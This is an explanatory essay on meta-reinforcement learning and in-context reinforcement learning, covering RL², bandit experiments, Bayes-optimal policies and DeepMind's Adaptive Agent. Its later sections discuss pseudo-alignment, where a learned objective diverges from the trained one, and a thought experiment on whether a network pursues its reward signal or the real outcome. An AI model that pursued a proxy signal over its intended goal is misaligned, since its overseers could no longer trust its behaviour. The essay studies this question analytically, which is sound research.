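# Nested objectives in meta-reinforcement learning and in-context reinforcement learning

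## How a network can learn to do reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, using a number called the reward that indicates how well each action turned out. In meta-reinforcement learning, engineers use this method to train a neural network on many related problems, until the network can itself get better at a new problem from that problem's rewards alone, with no further training. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in which the training needs a lot of data but produces a learner that needs little. There are then two learning processes, a slow one that shapes the network and a fast one that runs inside it, and it is not obvious that both aim at the same thing.

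### A row of slot machines

The standard toy problem is a row of slot machines, each of which pays one coin or nothing with its own probability, which the player doesn't know. Statisticians call the row a multi-armed bandit and each machine an arm. At every step the player, or *agent*, takes an *action* by choosing an arm, and the coin (or its absence) is the *reward*. A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In a maze, it would include the agent's position. The bandit has only one state, because pulling an arm doesn't change the machines. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually written as the probability of each action in each state.

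The *return* is what the agent collects over time. Most work discounts it, which means multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Reinforcement learning usually aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. Three pulls that pay 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 1.81 if the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and of 2 if there is no discount. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, Jensen (2023) gives three interpretations of $\gamma$. It can express a preference for early rewards, represent a chance of $1-\gamma$ at every step that the game will end, or simply make learning less noisy. Jensen notes that the last interpretation fits practice best, because researchers generally evaluate trained agents without a discount. So even with one agent and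 one bandit, the return used in training may differ from the return that researchers want to maximize.

An agent that knew the payout rates would always pull the best arm. An agent that doesn't know them can use each pull both to earn a payout and to learn about the arm's rate. Suppose there are two arms, and every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After $s$ payouts in $n$ pulls of an arm, the best estimate of its rate is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. If the first pull of the left arm pays nothing, its estimate drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and the right arm, still at 1/2, becomes the better choice. But an agent that always chooses the arm with the higher estimate can get stuck. If the right arm actually pays half the time, its estimate may well stay above 1/3 forever, and the agent will then never return to the left arm, even if that arm pays nine times in ten. Avoiding this requires *exploration*,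 which means pulling an arm partly to learn about its payout rate.

### Fixed weights, changing activations

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by way of a large set of stored numbers, its *weights*. Training changes the weights, a little at a time. The *activations* are the intermediate values that the network computes from a particular input, and they differ from one step to the next whether or not anyone is training it. In a recurrent network some of the activations, the hidden state, feed back in at the next step, and so the network has a memory. For a bandit the whole arrangement fits in two expressions:

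$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are the previous action and reward, and $\theta$ denotes the weights. The weights have no time index because they don't change during play.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, built a small system of this kind, with 48 hidden units, for two-armed bandits. At each step it received the last action, the last reward and the number of the pull. When the trained network meets a new pair of arms, its hidden state starts from a fixed initial value that holds no information about them. If it pulls the left arm and gets no reward, "left" and "0" arrive as inputs at the next step and change the hidden state, which changes the probabilities of the two actions. If it then pulls the right arm and gets a reward, the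 inputs "right" and "1" change the hidden state again. After some dozens of pulls, the network pulls one arm nearly all the time. From its pulls alone, it appears to have learned which arm is better, although its weights have not changed since the first pull.

The learning must therefore happen in the activations. Jensen looked for it there in a similar network he had trained. He averaged the hidden state over 100 runs for each of several payout rates and reduced the result to two dimensions. The paths all started at one point and ended in different regions depending on the payout rate. The network also took longer to settle when the two machines paid at similar rates. So the hidden state records which machines the network is facing, but this kind of plot cannot show how the network computes its next pull from that record.

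Fixed-weight learning is older than these systems. Wang and colleagues trace it to work from around 1990, and in particular to Hochreiter and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks this way in 2001. At each step, those networks received the correct answer to the previous step. The 2016 systems received a reward instead, which shows how good the chosen arm was on that pull but gives no information about the other arm.

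### The outer loop

A second, slower process sets the weights. For each round of training, Wang and colleagues drew two new payout rates, each uniformly at random from 0 to 1, reset the hidden state, and let the network make 100 pulls. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the weights so that actions that had led to more reward than expected became more likely in similar circumstances. After 20,000 rounds (two million pulls), they set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new pairs of rates.

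The payouts largely explain why training produces a learner even though nobody put a bandit algorithm into the network. The average payout rate is 1/2, so a network that always pulled the same arm, alternated between arms, or followed any other schedule fixed in advance would average 50 coins in 100 pulls. A player who knew the better arm from the start would average about 67, because the larger of two such random rates is 2/3 on average. A network can average more than 50 only if its later pulls depend on earlier payouts, so a training algorithm that keeps whatever earns more coins will push the network toward using those payouts. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point for tasks in general. When different tasks call for different strategies, the agent has to use what it has observed to act according to which task it is probably in.

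The slow process is the *outer loop*, and whatever the trained network does, with its weights fixed, to improve its play on a new task is the *inner learner*. In the system of Duan and colleagues, RL², the weights encode the fast learning algorithm and the activations store its current state. (In another family of methods the inner process changes weights too, by a few steps of gradient descent on each new task. Those methods raise different questions, because an engineer writes down the inner objective.)

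The inner learner's abilities depend on the *task distribution*, which is the set of tasks the outer loop draws from, along with their probabilities. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a racing game in which the slipperiness of the track varies. Over many tracks, the outer loop can instill the skills they all require, such as how to steer and when to brake, while the inner learner has to find out how slippery the current track is. The drawback, as Beck and colleagues point out, is that a learning algorithm fitted to one task distribution may do worse on others.

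They also show that the same system can be described with a single level. In this description, all the play on one task is one long problem, and the identity of the task is a part of the state that the agent cannot see. The trained network is then a policy that maps a history of observations, actions and rewards to the next action, and "learning" is a name for the way its actions depend on that history. Both descriptions are valid, so the mathematics alone does not settle whether to count one thing pursuing reward or two.

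Newer papers usually call this ability in-context reinforcement learning. Many of the systems they study are transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer can read the record of past actions and rewards directly as input, called its *context*, whereas a recurrent network must compress that record into a hidden state. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) applies the term to any model that uses its interaction history to infer the structure of the task and choose better actions while its parameters stay the same. This definition doesn't specify the mechanism, and it includes RL², Wang and colleagues' system, and algorithm distillation, which trains a network to imitate the records of another learner's progress.

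*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that scores on a new task rise as the context grows, even though the parameters are frozen. It argues that the only plausible explanation seems to be that some process of reinforcement learning runs in the forward pass, the computation from input to output. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the same idea as a hypothesis, which is the safer wording because a network would also score higher as its context grew if it merely recognized which of several familiar kinds of task it was facing and switched to a ready-made policy for that kind.

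### Steps, episodes and trials

A *step* is one action and its outcome. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from its start state to its end. A *trial* is all the episodes on one task, during which the network keeps its memory. In a maze, an episode lasts many steps and ends when the agent finds the target or runs out of time. The next episode returns it to a start position in the same maze. Because the memory persists, what the agent saw on the first attempt can shorten the second. In the bandit, each pull is a one-step episode, and 100 pulls on the same arms make a trial. Each new trial starts with new arms and an empty memory.

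These are Duan and colleagues' terms, and other papers use them differently. Wang and colleagues call a single pull a "trial" and the whole run of 100 an "episode". DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) does the same in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The team notes in a footnote that this reverses Duan and colleagues' usage, and prefers it because "trial" then means what it does in research on human behavior. Beck and colleagues follow Duan and colleagues but offer "lifetime" as a synonym for the trial. Depending on the paper, then, a network that "maximizes reward over an episode" may be maximizing it over one attempt or over everything it does before its memory is wiped. The difference matters because an agent that maximizes reward over the longer span has reason to give up coins early on to find the better arm.

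### A vocabulary for objectives

The terms for discussing such a network's objective come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical paper on the safety of machine learning in general. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. The paper's example is a bottle cap. Its human designer searched for a design that works, and the cap keeps water in the bottle very well without searching for anything.

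Training a network is a search through possible weights, so the training algorithm is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer*, and they call the criterion it uses to select weights the *base objective*. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected return. The trained model is usually not an optimizer itself. If it does run its own search, they call it a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"), and the objective it uses in that search is its *mesa-objective*. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the whole network by the kind of algorithm it runs, not a smaller agent inside it. The mesa-objective is whatever objective the base optimizer happened to find that gave good results in training, and no programmer specifies it.

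A system's *behavioral objective* is the objective its behavior appears to optimize. More formally, it is the reward function that a perfect method of inferring goals from behavior would recover. Every system has a behavioral objective, even if it is trivial (a bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap), so a system can have one without having a mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about *pseudo-alignment*, in which a mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. In their thought experiment, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door or, just as competently, to a red object. Rewards in training could not have distinguished these two goals, since both earned the same. If the agent instead got lost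 in the new maze, that would not be evidence for either goal.

Meta-reinforcement learning is hard to place in this scheme. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from *meta-optimization*, in which the task itself is to produce a good optimizer, and say that meta-optimization is not their concern. They use "mesa-optimization" for any case in which a model ends up optimizing because that helps with its task. A bandit network seems to fit both descriptions, because its designers wanted a learner but rewarded only coins. Hubinger and colleagues cite RL² as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, but whether its inner learner searches over options in the sense of their definition is a separate question.

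A few pulls into a trial, such a network might try the arm that has so far paid less. Taken by itself, the pull looks like a choice of information over coins, but the outer loop selected the network's weights for the coins they earned over whole trials. The network may estimate future payout and choose the pull to raise that estimate, or two million pulls of training may only have disposed it to respond to certain histories in certain ways. This raises the question of how many objectives there are when engineers train a network to learn from reward, and whose they are.

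## What the outer loop maximizes

The outer objective is the only objective in these systems that people specify explicitly. RL² uses the standard reinforcement learning objective but applies it over a longer period of interaction than usual, and much of what is distinctive about the trained network results from that longer period.

### One trial in RL²

A trial starts when the training program draws a task. In the most demanding experiment by Duan and colleagues, the task is to find a target in a maze on a five-by-five grid, which the agent sees as first-person images. The layout and the target's position stay the same for the whole trial, which consists of two episodes of up to 250 steps each. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and loses 0.04 for every step, so shorter routes give a higher total reward.

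At each step the network receives the current state (here an image), its last action, the reward that followed, and a *termination flag*, which is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The flag marks the jump from the target back to a start position, which might otherwise look like an ordinary move in the maze. Before the first action, the program uses fixed dummy values for the last action and reward. The network then updates its hidden state and chooses an action as the bandit network does.

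The program carries the hidden state over from the first episode to the second and resets it only when sampling a new maze. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that cleared part of the hidden state after every episode, and found no improvement.

Duan and colleagues updated the weights only between batches of trials, using trust region policy optimization, a standard *policy-gradient* method. Like the algorithm that trained the bandit network, it makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. (The "trust region" is a limit on how far one update may move the policy.) Nothing in this algorithm is specific to meta-learning; Duan and colleagues changed the problem they gave it. The sum of rewards continues past the end of the first episode, so a step that reveals the target in the first episode gets credit for the shorter route in the second.

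The agent trained on 1,000 combinations of maze layout and target position and was tested on 1,000 others. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second route was no longer than the first.

### Return and regret

Beck and colleagues write out the outer objective of RL². With $n$ episodes of $T$ steps in a trial, it is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid M,\theta)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{nT-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]\right]$$

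Here $M$ is a task, $p(M)$ is the task distribution, and $\tau$ is everything that happens in one trial. The inner average is over the randomness in one task's rewards and in the network's own choices. The outer average is over tasks. The step counter $t$ doesn't reset when a new episode starts, so the discount keeps shrinking rewards across the whole trial.

This formula has no term for learning, so learning raises a network's score only by increasing the number of coins the network wins. A coin won by luck adds as much to the score as one won by identifying the better arm.

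Duan and colleagues say that maximizing this objective is equivalent to minimizing *regret*, the reward an agent gives up by not playing the best arm from the start. The reason is easiest to see in a bandit without a discount. Let $\mu_a$ be the payout rate of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ the rate of the best arm. Over $N$ pulls, the average regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right)\right]=N\,\mathbb{E}[\mu^*]-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\right]$$

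The first term on the right depends only on which bandits the program draws, so changing the weights cannot affect it. The second term is the expected return. Raising the expected return by one coin therefore lowers the regret by one coin. With two arms and 100 pulls, the first term is about 66.7, so a network that averages 60 coins has a regret of about 6.7. The same argument holds with a discount, as long as both sums use it.

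The outer loop minimizes regret averaged over the task distribution, for a trial of fixed length. Theorists have mostly designed bandit algorithms to limit how fast regret grows as the number of pulls becomes very large. Duan and colleagues note that this leaves some room to beat the published algorithms in short trials.

Wang and colleagues independently developed almost the same system, and they cite Duan and colleagues' paper as closely related work that appeared while they were finishing theirs. Their bandit network uses a different kind of recurrent memory and was trained with a different policy-gradient method (advantage actor-critic), but the outer objective is again the reward collected over a whole trial. On two-armed bandits with independent payout rates, the network had lower regret than Thompson sampling, a classic method that draws a random guess at the payout rates, weighted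 by plausibility, and pulls the arm that is best under that guess. They averaged the network's regret over the best five of 100 training configurations, which they picked using a separate set of test trials. The two papers differ mainly in their tasks. Duan and colleagues used distributions with little structure, such as arms with unrelated rates, whereas Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with regularities a network could exploit.

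### Why the best policy is Bayes-optimal

The formula for $J$ also determines what the best possible inner learner would do. The agent can't see which task it is in, but its history contains evidence of it. According to probability theory, the agent should multiply each task's *prior*, the task's probability before any play, by the probability that the task would have produced the observed rewards. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the *posterior*.

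Take one arm whose payout rate $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and suppose that it has paid three times in four pulls. The prior is the same for every $p$. An arm with rate $p$ produces three payouts and one failure, in a given order, with probability $p^3(1-p)$. The posterior is therefore proportional to $p^3(1-p)$, and its average is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^3(1-p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^3(1-p)\,dp}=\frac{1/30}{1/20}=\frac{4}{6}$$

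This is the rule $(s+1)/(n+2)$ with three payouts in four pulls. The estimate is lower than the observed 3/4 because a uniform prior has the same effect as one extra payout and one extra failure. If the fifth pull pays, the estimate rises to 5/7, and if it doesn't, it drops to 4/7. The order of the payouts doesn't matter, so the counts of payouts and failures for each arm are a *sufficient statistic*, meaning they contain everything in the history that bears on that arm's payout rate.

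The next step is to treat the posterior as part of the state. The agent doesn't know the task, but it can always compute its own posterior, so the new problem has no hidden part. Beck and colleagues call it a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. If $s$ is the visible state and $b$ the posterior, the highest expected return from here to the end of the trial satisfies

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma\,V(s',b')\;\middle|\;s,b,a\right]$$

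where $s'$ and $b'$ are the state and posterior after the action. ($V$ also depends on how many steps are left, which the formula omits.) The policy that always takes the maximizing action is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return given the prior and the observations so far. Since $b'$ appears on the right-hand side, the value of a pull includes the later use of whatever the pull reveals, and this is the source of the policy's exploration.

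If the prior is the training distribution $p(M)$, a Bayes-optimal policy maximizes $J$ almost by definition, since both refer to expected return under the same distribution. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) offers an explanation of how a network could learn to behave this way without being given a prior or an update rule. If the training program draws each arm's payout rate uniformly, then among trials in which an arm has paid three times in its first four pulls, the fifth pull of that arm will pay about two thirds of the time. A network that fits the frequencies in its training data will therefore act on an estimate of two thirds. Drawing tasks at random and hiding their identity in effect does the Bayesian filtering, so the network only has to fit the outcomes. Programming the Bayes-optimal policy directly would require an explicit model of the tasks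 and an exact calculation that is infeasible for all but the simplest ones, whereas meta-training requires only the ability to draw tasks.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 20 memory cells, which they trained on sequences of ten tosses to predict coins of unknown bias. In theory, the ideal predictor needs one memory state for each combined count of heads and tails, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same state. These states form a regular lattice. When the researchers reduced the trained network's memory to two dimensions, the plot closely resembled that lattice. They add that training doesn't force a network to merge histories that could share a state, and that in practice networks often keep them separate.

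The same recipe produces a different learner when the outer objective changes, even if the tasks and network stay the same. Ortega and colleagues describe a version in which an expert that knows each training task supplies the right action, and the outer loop selects weights that predict the expert's actions. The best network on that objective does Thompson sampling, which means it imitates each possible expert with the probability that the expert's task is the current one. This strategy is not Bayes-optimal for reward.

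The task distribution matters as much as the score. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, one arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and only their positions are unknown. A single reward from the left arm then makes it 90% likely that the left arm is the better one, so the estimated reward rates become 0.82 for the left arm and 0.18 for the right. If the rates were instead independent and uniformly distributed, the same reward would give estimates of 2/3 and 1/2. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on bandits with linked arms did better on such bandits than networks trained on independent arms. Designers choose the task distribution, usually for convenience, and the outer loop builds it into the weights as a prior.

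An average also doesn't show the spread of results. A policy that earns 80 coins on every task has the same expected return as one that earns 95 on four tasks out of five and 20 on the fifth, so the outer loop ranks them equally. Ortega and colleagues warn that strategies selected this way are insensitive to risk and can be brittle when the training tasks are based on a wrong model of the world.

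### How close training comes

All of this concerns the policy that is best on the outer objective. Ortega and colleagues make what they call "a very strong assumption", that training finds this policy. For it to hold, the network must be able to represent the Bayes-optimal policy, and training must reach that policy through small local changes to the weights.

The assumption holds up well on small problems. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained ten networks on each of ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks. Trials lasted only 20 steps, and the tasks were chosen so that the optimal behavior could be computed. The networks behaved differently from one another early in training, then converged on behavior almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Because several policies can be optimal in the bandit tasks, the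 match there is in reward, and the networks earned practically the same reward as an optimal policy.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal computations. They trained a second network to translate the meta-trained network's memory states into those of the Bayes-optimal agent, and the translated states led to nearly the same outputs. Translation in the other direction was less reliable, probably because the meta-trained networks kept distinctions, such as the order of heads and tails, that the optimal agent drops. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that translated well. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to keep a trace of all its inputs, so finding the counts in a network's memory is weak evidence that it uses them, and the match in behavior is the stronger result.

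Duan and colleagues had tried much larger bandits four years earlier. They mainly compared their results with the Gittins index, a 1979 method that computes a number for each arm from its record and pulls the arm with the highest number. The table gives average coins over 1,000 bandits with uniformly distributed payout rates. "Greedy" always pulls the arm with the best record so far. The last column is the theoretical average for a player who knows the best arm from the start, which is $N\cdot k/(k+1)$ for $k$ arms and $N$ pulls.

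| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Gittins index | RL² | Best arm known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 90.9 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 98.0 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 405.8 | 401.6 | 416.7 |
| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 437.8 | 432.5 | 454.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 | 490.2 |

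With ten arms and 100 pulls, RL² earned 83.5 coins and the Gittins index 82.8. A generic training method had thus produced a bandit player about as good as one that took mathematicians considerable effort to find. No policy can beat the Bayes-optimal one on average, but the Gittins index is Bayes-optimal for a different game, one that never ends and in which later rewards count for less. These games ended after a fixed number of pulls, and Duan and colleagues also had to approximate the index.

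With 500 pulls and 50 arms, however, RL² earned 438.9 coins, about 5% fewer than the Gittins index's 463.7. A player who knew the best arm would average 490 coins. Measured against that average, RL²'s regret was about 51 coins, nearly twice the Gittins index's regret of about 26.

The network may have been unable to represent a policy that closes this gap, or the outer loop may have failed to find one. To separate these explanations, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture by supervised learning to copy the Gittins strategy's choices in recorded games. On new bandits, the copy performed as well as the Gittins strategy itself, so weights that close the gap exist, and policy-gradient training on reward had not found them. Supervised training was easier because it provided the right action at every step, while policy-gradient training had to identify the good pulls from the rewards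 collected over a long trial.

Duan and colleagues conclude that a better outer-loop algorithm would help. That seems right, but some of the shortfall may come from the objective they trained on. They trained with a discount factor of 0.99 but reported scores in which all coins count equally. With that discount, a coin on the last of 500 pulls has less than a hundredth of the weight of a coin on the first, and the first 100 pulls carry about 64% of the total weight. A policy that was perfect on the training objective could therefore settle on an arm too soon for a 500-pull game and lose some coins on the reported score. The copying test places the shortfall in the outer loop, but it can't distinguish the effect of discounting from a failure of search, because its target behavior came from the Gittins strategy and not from the discounted objective.

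Their experiments on random decision problems show a similar pattern. Each problem had ten states and five actions, with random rewards and random effects of the actions, and each episode lasted ten steps. With ten episodes per trial, RL² collected a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. With 100 episodes, RL² collected 1,913.7 and the best hand-designed algorithm 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² did well in short trials because it started to exploit what it knew sooner. A ten-episode trial has 100 steps, so an agent can try each of the 50 combinations of state and action only twice on average, which is not enough to learn the problem properly. They think the outer loop's problem becomes harder to solve in longer trials.

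How far training gets also depends on the random initial weights. In the maze experiment, results varied greatly between runs that differed only in these weights, and the route lengths above come from the best run. Even that agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again in the second episode. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem in a task modeled on a 1949 experiment with monkeys. The agent repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always brings a reward, so a single choice is enough to reveal the right one. With the best settings and the better of two architectures, 43% of training runs reached top performance. The other runs learned worse policies, although they had the same objective and the same kind of tasks.

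A trained network's behavior is thus an unreliable guide to its outer objective. If a network seems to stop exploring too early, that could be optimal for the discount its designers used, or it could be a flaw that more training would remove. The label "Bayes-optimal", used without qualification, describes the target of training, which a trained network may not have reached. Researchers have checked this closely only on problems as small as those Mikulik and colleagues studied.

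### The same loop on a much larger scale

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), the best-known attempt to scale up RL². AdA acts in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task combines a landscape, a goal, and rules about what happens when certain objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. Some rules can be hidden, so the agent often has to discover them by experiment. It gets reward only while its goal is satisfied. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds. In training, a trial has one to six episodes, and as in RL², the agent's memory persists from one episode to the next.

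The main single-player agent has 353 million parameters and uses a transformer instead of the recurrent network. The team trained it for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Architecture limited adaptation in this world, unlike in Duan and colleagues' bandits. In a comparison at equal size, a plain recurrent network did not adapt, while one with attention over its stored activations came close to the transformer.

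On more than 80% of new tasks drawn from the training distribution, AdA scored higher in its last episode when it was given more episodes. The team gave 30 hand-made tasks to AdA and to human players. Both improved over repeated episodes at roughly the same pace, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The humans solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never comes up in the training world. Larger models, longer memories and a bigger pool of tasks all raised AdA's scores, and the first two helped most when it had many episodes to learn from.

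AdA's outer loop does not maximize $J$ in its simple form. Most tasks drawn at random are too easy or too hard to learn much from, so the team used an automatic curriculum that draws training tasks from an archive of those on which the agent's estimated regret is highest. This worked much better than uniform sampling. But because the archive changes as the agent improves, there is no fixed training distribution $p(M)$, and so no single prior for which the finished agent should be Bayes-optimal. Ortega and colleagues had pointed out that one can change a learner's attitude to risk by making the task distribution depend on its performance. The AdA team adopted the curriculum to make training more efficient, but by the same logic it shifts the outer objective away from average performance and toward the tasks where the agent still falls short.

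For the first four billion steps, the outer loop also trained AdA to match the action probabilities of a smaller agent that had already learned from reward. To measure the effect of this copying, the team compared two networks of the same size. One learned from reward alone, while the other began by copying a snapshot of the first and then continued learning from reward. The second network ended with much higher scores, especially on the tasks where agents do worst, even when the team counted the snapshot's training experience toward its total. The team thinks copying helps an agent get past harmful representations that form early in training. As with the copied Gittins strategy, the network could do better than it had when trained from scratch on reward, although here the teacher was no better designed than the network that copied it.

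By 2025 and 2026, only some of the systems that researchers classify as in-context reinforcement learning used return over a trial as their outer objective. The outer loop of algorithm distillation, for example, trains the weights to predict another learner's actions, regardless of the reward those actions earned.

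## Reward as a training signal and reward as an input

In much of reinforcement learning, the training program uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, and the network receives only the state or an image of it. Wang and colleagues also give the network the reward as an input, as does RL². This input lets the network learn within a trial, but it is not enough to show that the network pursues reward.

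### Two uses of one number

The copy that the training program uses is the *training reward*, $r^{\text{train}}$, and the copy that the network observes is the *reward input*, $r^{\text{in}}$. In simplified form, they enter the system like this:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_t \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=f_\theta(h_t,a_t,r^{\text{in}}_t)$$

The left-hand expression is the policy-gradient update. The gradient is the change in the weights that would make action $a_t$ more likely, and $\hat{A}_t$, which is computed from the training rewards, measures how much more reward followed that action than expected. The right-hand expression is the network's memory, which takes in the reward input.

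Suppose the network pulls the left arm and receives a reward of 1. As an input, the reward changes the hidden state before the next pull, and its effect ends when the program resets the memory for a new trial. The training signal contributes to a small change in the weights only after the trial, and that change affects every later trial, on other arms. When Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero for testing, the training signal no longer had any effect, but the reward input worked as before.

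The two signals differ slightly even in ordinary training. The update also included a bonus for keeping the choice of action random, which the network never received as an input. Wang and colleagues reduced this bonus from full weight to zero over bandit training.

When the researchers removed the bandit network's reward input and kept its other inputs, performance fell to chance on all bandit tasks, as they had expected. Without the reward input, the network's history contains only its own actions and a clock, so it can do no better than a schedule of pulls fixed in advance, whatever its goal and however long its training. The training reward cannot replace this input, because it changes only the weights, and the arms are new in every trial.

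### From dependence to a goal

One could argue from the ablation that reward must be the network's goal, because the network depends on the reward input and what it depends on steers its behavior.

The first premise is true of these bandits but not of every meta-reinforcement learning task. In the maze used by Duan and colleagues, the agent can see the target, and a termination flag indicates when an episode has ended. These two inputs carry most of the information in the reward, so the agent could in principle learn to return to the target without a reward input.

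The second premise is true if "steers" means that changing the input changes the behavior, but an input can steer behavior completely in this sense without being its goal. The bandit network also depends on its last action, because a reward reading of 1 is of little use without a record of which arm produced it, yet nobody would conclude that the last action is the network's goal. Similarly, a pilot in fog depends on the altimeter, and a false reading can cause a crash, but the pilot's aim is to stay clear of the ground.

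The conclusion therefore doesn't follow. All of the dependence that the ablation revealed could come from the use of reward as evidence about the task, which is how a Bayes-optimal agent uses it. By the time such an agent observes a reward, it can no longer change that reward and can maximize only the value of later play. In a bandit, the state doesn't change, so the reward input can affect later choices only through the posterior. The agent returns to an arm that has just paid because the payout is evidence of a high payout rate.

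Conversely, a network can be good at earning reward without depending on its reward input. If the left arm were the better one in every training trial, the outer loop would favor a network that always pulls left and ignores its reward input. The outer objective would be the same, and the network would be just as good at earning coins.

The coding of the input is also arbitrary. Engineers could show the network a 0 for every coin and a 1 for every miss without changing the training reward. The input would carry the same information, so the outer loop could train an equally good player, which would settle on arms that produce zeros. Learning within a trial therefore doesn't require the network to have a high input value as a goal. A network trained with the usual coding might still have acquired that goal, and the ablation can't rule that out.

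### Four candidates and an extra machine

The inner learner might pursue a high *reward input*, the number that the network receives. It might instead pursue the *training reward*, the number that the training program records, or the *state of the world* that produces both numbers, which in a bandit is the coins. It might also pursue *nothing*, and just implement a mapping from histories to actions that did well in training.

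The last option is more plausible than it sounds. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, an online discussion of Wang and colleagues' result, calls it "extremely basic RL theory". When an agent cannot see everything relevant to its choice, a good policy has to depend on the agent's history. On this view, explaining why a policy explores and then settles on an arm does not require attributing a goal to it.

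The following thought experiment is not from the literature. Suppose engineers train a network on three physical slot machines. Whenever a coin drops into the tray, a sensor sends a 1 along two separate wires, one to the network and one to the training program. After training, the engineers freeze the weights and replace one machine with a fake that drops no coins but sends a 1 along the network's wire whenever the network chooses it. If the training program were still running, it would record a 0.

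The network of Wang and colleagues could not detect the fake. Its only inputs are its last action, the reading and the number of the pull, and its training could have included a machine that paid every time. A good player should settle on the fake, and over 100 pulls it would collect nearly 100 readings of 1 and hardly any coins. This would not show that the network had abandoned coins for the number on its input, because a network that pursued coins would do the same if the reading were its only evidence about them.

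Telling the candidates apart requires the network to have a second source of information. Suppose that since the beginning of training it has had a camera that shows the coin tray and the training program's record, and that it has learned to use both. It also helps to have a second fake machine that visibly drops a coin on every pull while both wires carry a 0. The table shows how we would expect a competent network to behave once it has tried the fake machine.

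| What the network pursues | Reading 1, no coin, no camera | Reading 1, no coin, camera shows the tray and a record of 0 | Reading 0, camera shows a coin and a record of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward input | Keeps choosing it | Keeps choosing it | Abandons it |
| Training reward | Keeps choosing it | Abandons it | Abandons it |
| Coins | Keeps choosing it | Abandons it | Keeps choosing it |
| Nothing | Probably keeps choosing it | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

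If the network pursues no objective, its behavior depends on how the learned mapping extends to combinations of inputs that never occurred in training. This candidate explanation is compatible with any result in the last two columns, so a single choice would not refute it. It would be a poor explanation if the network's choices matched one of the other rows across many different fakes, including ones with new appearances.

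Training on ordinary machines alone cannot settle the matter. If $c_t$ is the number of coins dropped at step $t$, then in every training trial

$$r^{\text{in}}_t=r^{\text{train}}_t=c_t\quad\text{for every } t.$$

For any given history, all three quantities therefore add up to the same return and give the same $\hat{A}_t$. Two networks with the same action probabilities on all of these histories earn the same expected score, even if one would choose the fake machine and the other would avoid it, so the score is no basis for predicting which one training will produce. Training may still favor one of them, because the size and direction of a weight update depend on the network's internal structure, and some structures may be easier to reach from the initial weights.

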